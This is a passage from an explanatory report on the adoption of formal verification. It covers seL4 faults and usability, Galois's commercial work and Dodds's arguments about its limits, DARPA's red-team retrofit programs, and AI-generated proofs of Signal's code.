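- **Atoll** needs many cores, and probably x86 processors. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) thanks a Neutrality engineer for finding and fixing a crash in the unverified x86 code for virtual machines. If Neutrality uses that code, it needs two major proofs that do not yet exist.
- **HENSOLDT Cyber's chip** is close to a verified configuration but may not be one. In the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms*, the only physical RISC-V board with a proof is the HiFive Unleashed. Ariane, the basis of the company's chip, has none.
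- **The ONVO L60** probably had an Arm processor in 2024, since Qu named RISC-V and a newer generation of Arm as future options. If it was a 64-bit processor, the kernel had at most a proof of functional correctness when production began, because the integrity proof came in April 2025. If NIO used the mixed-criticality version or ran the kernel on several cores, even that proof did not apply.

For SureVoice, KOS, AltaCrypt and Magnetite, the public sources do not identify a configuration.

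### The faults fixed in 2026

The Foundation released seL4 17.0.0 in the autumn of 2026. The release fixed faults in unverified configurations and followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of the faults. The Foundation said some of the changes were relevant to security and recommended that users upgrade.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes similar faults in detail. The worst was in the x86 code for virtual machines, a configuration that had no proof. A malicious guest system, working with the program that manages it, could make the kernel jump to an address of the attacker's choice and run the attacker's code with full control of the machine. The attack was possible in three successive releases.

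Another fault also affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program could remove a page table (the structure the processor uses to find a page of memory) and keep its capability for the page. If the program then asked the kernel to clear that page from the processor's cache, the kernel tried to use an address that no longer pointed to any memory, and the whole system crashed. The proofs assume that cache operations work correctly, so they could not expose the mistake. The fault was in every earlier version, including the 32-bit Arm configuration with the fullest set of proofs. In March 2026 Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel crashes, which is true only if assumptions like the one about cache operations hold.

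Probably few systems were exposed to the crash, because the standard frameworks Microkit and CAmkES do not give programs the capabilities that the attack requires. The fault does not contradict the proved theorem, which never covered cache operations. But a buyer could easily take "verified" to mean that no program can crash the kernel, which was false for years.

The July release also offers evidence in favor of more proofs, since several of the faults it fixed were discovered while Proofcraft was verifying the mixed-criticality version. But users benefit from these discoveries only after upgrading, and both 16.0.0 and 17.0.0 require changes to software that calls the kernel directly. That may delay upgrades in cars and military equipment, where even a small change can require a new round of tests.

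### Has seL4 become easy to use?

Heiser blames seL4's slow uptake mainly on the difficulty of building on it. A company has to supply the drivers, file system and network software that a microkernel leaves out before its own application can run. Few engineers have the expertise to design these components well. Heiser writes that most successful deployments came from close collaboration with seL4's creators or from companies that hired several UNSW graduates. In *Secure OS*, Heiser (2025) also introduces LionsOS under the heading "Stop The Train Wrecks!" and complains of an "arcane build system".

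NIO's experience supports this account. Its engineers had to write their own software for memory, files, networks and devices. They then had to add tools to monitor the resulting system and the standard interfaces that existing programs use. Qu called the shortage of developers with microkernel experience "an ongoing challenge".

By March 2026 Heiser considered the usability problem "now addressed", above all by KOS and LionsOS. LionsOS is a kit of small modules, each running in its own isolated process. An engineer chooses the modules and the connections between them when building the system, and does not have to handle capabilities directly. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver has 4,775. The Foundation's website runs on LionsOS.

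This is good evidence that building on seL4 has become easier, but it comes from the group that develops LionsOS, and a student there can presumably ask the kernel's creators for help. Stronger evidence would be an outside company shipping a product without their help. Heiser says LionsOS is going into third-party products, citing a January 2026 LinkedIn announcement by a company called ExploitChance. The better-known adopters in the same article, NIO, Neutrality and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, each developed their own framework.

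LionsOS suits embedded devices whose structure stays fixed while they run, which excludes many general-purpose computers. Where it has no driver of its own, it can run a Linux driver in a virtual machine, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices. Running a driver this way also depends on the IOMMU to stop the device from overwriting the rest of memory, and the kernel proofs do not cover the IOMMU. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS itself to finish in 2027, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* still describes the system as ongoing research and development.

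Heiser's claim therefore looks premature, and the UNSW group is itself still working under PROVERS to make the system easier to use.

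## How far have the methods spread, judging by Galois's business and the Pentagon's own programs?

Private companies have paid Galois, one of the main HACMS contractors, to verify cryptographic code, but most of its sales talks end without a project. At the Pentagon, DARPA has likewise produced many tools and successful trials, but its own officials say the armed services have made little use of them.

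### What Galois sells

For HACMS, Galois used its Ivory language to write an autopilot for small drones. In *Proofs in the Wild* (2024), Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, describes the company as an employee-owned "contract research shop" of 110 people. Galois doesn't appear to publish how much of its income comes from government research and how much from commercial sales, but its projects give some idea of what each kind of customer buys.

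The best-documented commercial work is in cryptography. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that Galois had by then spent five years verifying cryptographic systems for industry. Engineers write the algorithm in Cryptol, a Galois language that stays close to the mathematics of the published standard. A tool called SAW then analyzes the compiled code, using symbols in place of actual keys and messages. Automatic solvers try to prove that the code gives the same result as the Cryptol version for every key and message.

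Amazon has been an important customer of Galois. One project covered parts of s2n, Amazon's software for encrypted internet connections. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists about 700 lines of code and more than three person-years of work for that project. Another project covered LibCrypto, Amazon's main cryptographic library. Galois first proved the core theorems for a few fixed key sizes. Proving them for keys of any size took nearly as much work again, although it had looked like a small extension.

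Galois's government work is broader, and some of it involves no proofs about code. It includes work under PROVERS and the CASE contract that Galois shared with its spinout, Tangram Flex. In late 2022 Galois merged with Adventium Labs, which specialized in system models written in AADL. Galois now offers Adventium's library of modeling tools, CAMET.

Adventium brought Galois a role in a major Army program, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, for which Bell and Sikorsky were developing competing helicopters. The Army wanted to know whether an outside company could modify each helicopter's computer system without the manufacturer's help. Galois modeled the planned changes to predict problems before engineers tried them in the laboratory. Smith, Payne and colleagues (2024) report in *Model Based Engineering Support for Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft* that some of the predicted problems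 occurred, notably errors in network configuration. The team did not record how many of its warnings were false alarms.

The best predictor of trouble was ambiguity in the design documents, such as two names for the same piece of hardware. Automated analysis of the models found fewer risks than a search for missing information did. Ambiguity is a problem for formal methods because nobody can prove anything about a design until its documents describe it consistently. Smith and colleagues also blame slow culture change and poor access to shared computing systems for holding back model-based engineering.

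The Army cancelled the helicopter in February 2024 because it had decided to rely on uncrewed reconnaissance. Galois's methods had therefore reached an acquisition program but not an aircraft in service.

### Why most buyers decline

Dodds has sat in on many of Galois's sales calls. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an essay based on a 2024 talk, Dodds argues that most proposed projects fail because they would cost the client more than they are worth.

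One reason is that the benefits of a proof come late. Engineers must write definitions and prove many minor results before they reach the theorem the client wants. A few months of work may produce only some definitions, while a few days of testing will usually find some bugs.

Many manufacturers also don't need fewer bugs. One maker of high-assurance systems told a colleague of Dodds that it neither won nor lost sales on reliability or security, and it already considered its product better than its competitors'. The company was writing millions of compliance tests, largely by hand, because it could not sell the product without them. It might have paid for a tool that reduced this work.

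Clients also struggle to understand what they have bought. For LibCrypto, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs mean. Caveats like these tend to disappear as engineers explain a result to executives and executives explain it to the publicity department, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. Even an expert like Dodds has not read the formal model of seL4 in detail, and he guesses that most of the kernel's users haven't either.

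Clients also have cheaper alternatives, and one with few tests and no code review should usually fix that first. LibCrypto was a good candidate for proofs because others had already spent years auditing and analyzing much of its code. Dodds concludes that if formal methods make sense only after everything else, the market shrinks to a few security-critical components in the richest and most cautious organizations.

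These are one person's recollections, and Dodds gives no count of the calls or their outcomes. But Dodds works for a company that sells formal methods, and so has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to sell.

### Which systems can have a specification

In a companion essay, *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds argues that cost is only part of the problem. Verifying a large, widely used C compiler such as GCC would be enormously expensive, but researchers know how to do it because they have verified a smaller one. Nobody would know how to start verifying a web browser, because there is no precise description of everything a browser should do.

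Dodds says a useful specification is usually mathematically simple and one that people can reason with. It describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world. Designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read and check incoming data) suit such specifications well. Most other software has only design documents, slides, user stories and tests. An old system's only complete specification may be its current behavior.

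The software of an old military aircraft is probably hard to specify, like the browser. HACMS and CASE avoided this problem by isolating most of the mission software in partitions and leaving it unproved. Dodds's argument is therefore not an objection to a cyber-retrofit, but it does limit what engineers can prove. They can prove that a flight planner receives only well-formed messages, but they may not be able to say what a correct flight planner would do.

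The survey by Huang and colleagues offers a rough test of the argument. Its latest version, from January 2026, lists 32 deployed systems with formal proofs, and 19 of them are compilers, software libraries or operating systems. The list also includes a web browser, Quark, but it is a weak counterexample. Its proofs concern security properties that a small kernel enforces, such as keeping one tab from interfering with another, and do not define correct behavior for the browser as a whole.

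The harder cases for Dodds are large control systems, of which these four are examples:

| System | Lines of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B nuclear power station | 150,000 | 250 |
| iFACTS air traffic control | 250,000 | More than 50 |
| Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft | 350,000 | Not given |
| Eurofighter Typhoon | 35,000 | 1.5 |

These systems show that proofs are possible well outside Dodds's short list, and that military aircraft had formally verified code before HACMS. They also come from fields where a regulator or military authority must approve the software, so the proofs could help sell the product, which fits Dodds's point about compliance.

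The survey can't show how common such projects are. Huang and colleagues found their examples through published research and a questionnaire, an approach that favors subjects academics like, such as compilers. They also count a system as deployed if the public can download it, even when hardly anyone uses it.

The methods have spread furthest in cryptography. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for two quantum-resistant algorithms in corecrypto, the cryptographic library in its phones and computers. According to the technology writer Luca Reinhardt, Apple says about 2.5 billion active devices run the library. That is thousands of times the number of cars likely to contain seL4.

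### The Pentagon's own record

Kathleen Fisher, who founded HACMS and later led DARPA's software research office, explains slow adoption differently from Dodds. She compares the defence industry to a homeowner who has good locks but leaves the doors open. Companies are "choosing not to use that technology", she said in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025). In Albon's *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (2025), she blames "learned helplessness", the belief that defence systems will always have vulnerabilities and that officials can only patch them after an attack. Dodds thinks engineers mostly understand their own costs and benefits. Publicity and good examples should help a great deal if Fisher is right, but if Dodds is, the tools have to become cheaper or more useful, or buyers have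 to start requiring them.

DARPA's paper on cyber resiliency supports both views. DARPA claims that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities "across nearly all existing and future DoD systems". But it also acknowledges that some of the methods require a lot of expertise, that training takes time, and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and demand more work at the start. DARPA says that the long-term benefits offset this investment, but it gives no figures.

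The claim about nearly all systems goes well beyond the trials, where engineers proved particular properties of small components. Fisher has been more careful in interviews, saying that formal methods will not solve every problem and that a skilled, well-funded enemy could probably still break in.

Officials also concede that the services have made little use of the technology. In *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) describe a later DARPA test on the MRZR, a light Army vehicle, in which hackers who got into the system still could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved. Yet they call this and similar successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Mills was the Army's adviser to DARPA's director at the time, so this is close to an official verdict. Albon reports that some DARPA tools have entered established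 acquisition programs, although adoption has been limited.

DARPA's strongest example of adoption at scale is outside the military. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, says that Amazon Web Services took early technology from HACMS, tested it, and now depends on formal methods every day to secure data and identify users. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* quotes McHenry as calling this evidence that the Pentagon is ready to do the same. Galois's contracts confirm that Amazon uses these methods, but defence contractors lack Amazon's specialists and its control over its own processes.

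### Red teams before and after

The Capstone projects should produce better evidence. Each lasts about 24 months, and DARPA shares its cost with an armed service, with NASA standing in for the Space Force. According to MilitarySpot, a red team attacks the existing system, engineers retrofit it with formal methods, and a red team attacks it again.

The projects will also measure the cost, time and expertise the work requires, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. Those figures are missing from the CASE trials. DARPA wants to use the results in a best-practices guide for other programs, and to shorten the Pentagon's process for authorizing a system to operate.

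The Air Force went first, with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Engineers are to run the new tools on past versions of the Reaper's software, from the operator's controls to the flight commands, and compare the tools with conventional testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the usual code analysis takes 12 to 18 months, and the Air Force hopes to shorten that. The Army was considering a line of acquisitions instead of a single vehicle.

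The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it had lower technical and cultural barriers than other weapons. That is sensible for a first attempt, but success on the Reaper would be weaker evidence that the methods can work on a system with older code or a less willing contractor. The project was public by June 2025, so if it takes the full 24 months, it would end around mid-2027.

The Resilient Software Systems Accelerator funds smaller, 18-month projects that pair developers of formal tools with defence contractors. DARPA (2025) expected these to start in December 2025, with the first of two red-team attacks around March 2026. A government team, not the contractor, runs both attacks. Projects that add seL4 to an existing system and measure the cost also qualify, so the Accelerator could supply the independent figures that seL4's users have not published.

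Comparing the two attacks may overstate what formal methods contribute, because after the first attack the engineers know where many of the vulnerabilities are and could fix some of them with ordinary repairs. The Accelerator partly accounts for this by having its first red team use commercial tools alongside the formal ones, which should show whether the formal tools find more. It will not show whether spending the same money on better tests would have improved security as much, which is the comparison Dodds's clients make.

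At a June 2025 meeting to promote these programs, McHenry announced "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). DARPA's later plans are more modest. In May 2026 it issued a request for information, *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods*, asking for ways to match the level of assurance to a system's mission, cost and lifetime. That is close to Dodds's view that a full proof is worth the money only for some software.

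### Does AI remove the cost barrier?

AI has already made some proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents that write specifications and proofs, and applied it to the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks, whereas the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe three ingredients:

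- A specification of the security properties, which an agent drafted under human guidance. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages.
- A mathematical model of the processor's instructions, so that the proofs apply to the compiled program.
- The proofs themselves, which count only if the proof checker Lean accepts every step.

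Schneier (2026), quoting Google DeepMind in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, notes that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents marked about 1% of the material for closer human inspection. As a test, the researchers put two old Signal bugs back into the program, and AlphaProof Code proved that each one violated a security theorem.

The researchers verified a small test program, not the whole app. The program uses Signal's library to set up two-person conversations and exchange messages. They left out key generation and assumed that the basic cryptographic operations are secure, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). These are still the first proofs to connect a widely used cryptographic protocol's security guarantees to its unmodified code.

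Signal is also the kind of software that Dodds considers easy to specify. Cryptographers had studied its protocol for years, and the survey of deployed systems includes an earlier verified implementation of it. AlphaProof Code therefore supports Dodds's claim that verification is mainly a matter of expense once there is a good specification. It is not evidence that AI can specify a browser or the mission software of an old drone.

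The specifications and the processor model together come to about 26,000 lines, three times the length of the C code in the first seL4 proof. People still have to judge whether those lines express what Signal's users need, but they can reuse the processor model for other programs on the same type of chip.

Mistakes in specifications are a danger even in cryptography. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library, two of them in the mathematical specification of a standard encryption algorithm. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the library's developers, who had said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If the report is right, the proofs showed that the code matched a faulty specification.

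For military software, proofs that take less work should help first where the specification is simple or already exists, as with message filters and general properties such as the absence of memory errors. AI could also repair proofs after a software update, one of the main aims of PROVERS, or extend the seL4 proofs to more of the configurations that companies use. Engineers would still have to agree on what the rest of a weapon's software should do. AI can draft a proposal for them, as the INSPECTA team's assistant did for the infant incubator.

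Cheaper proofs also won't interest a manufacturer that gains nothing from greater correctness. AI may change that too, because it makes bugs easier to find. Anthropic's reports helped the seL4 developers fix faults in 2026, and attackers can run similar searches. Bugs that a company has accepted as a cost of business may become more expensive.
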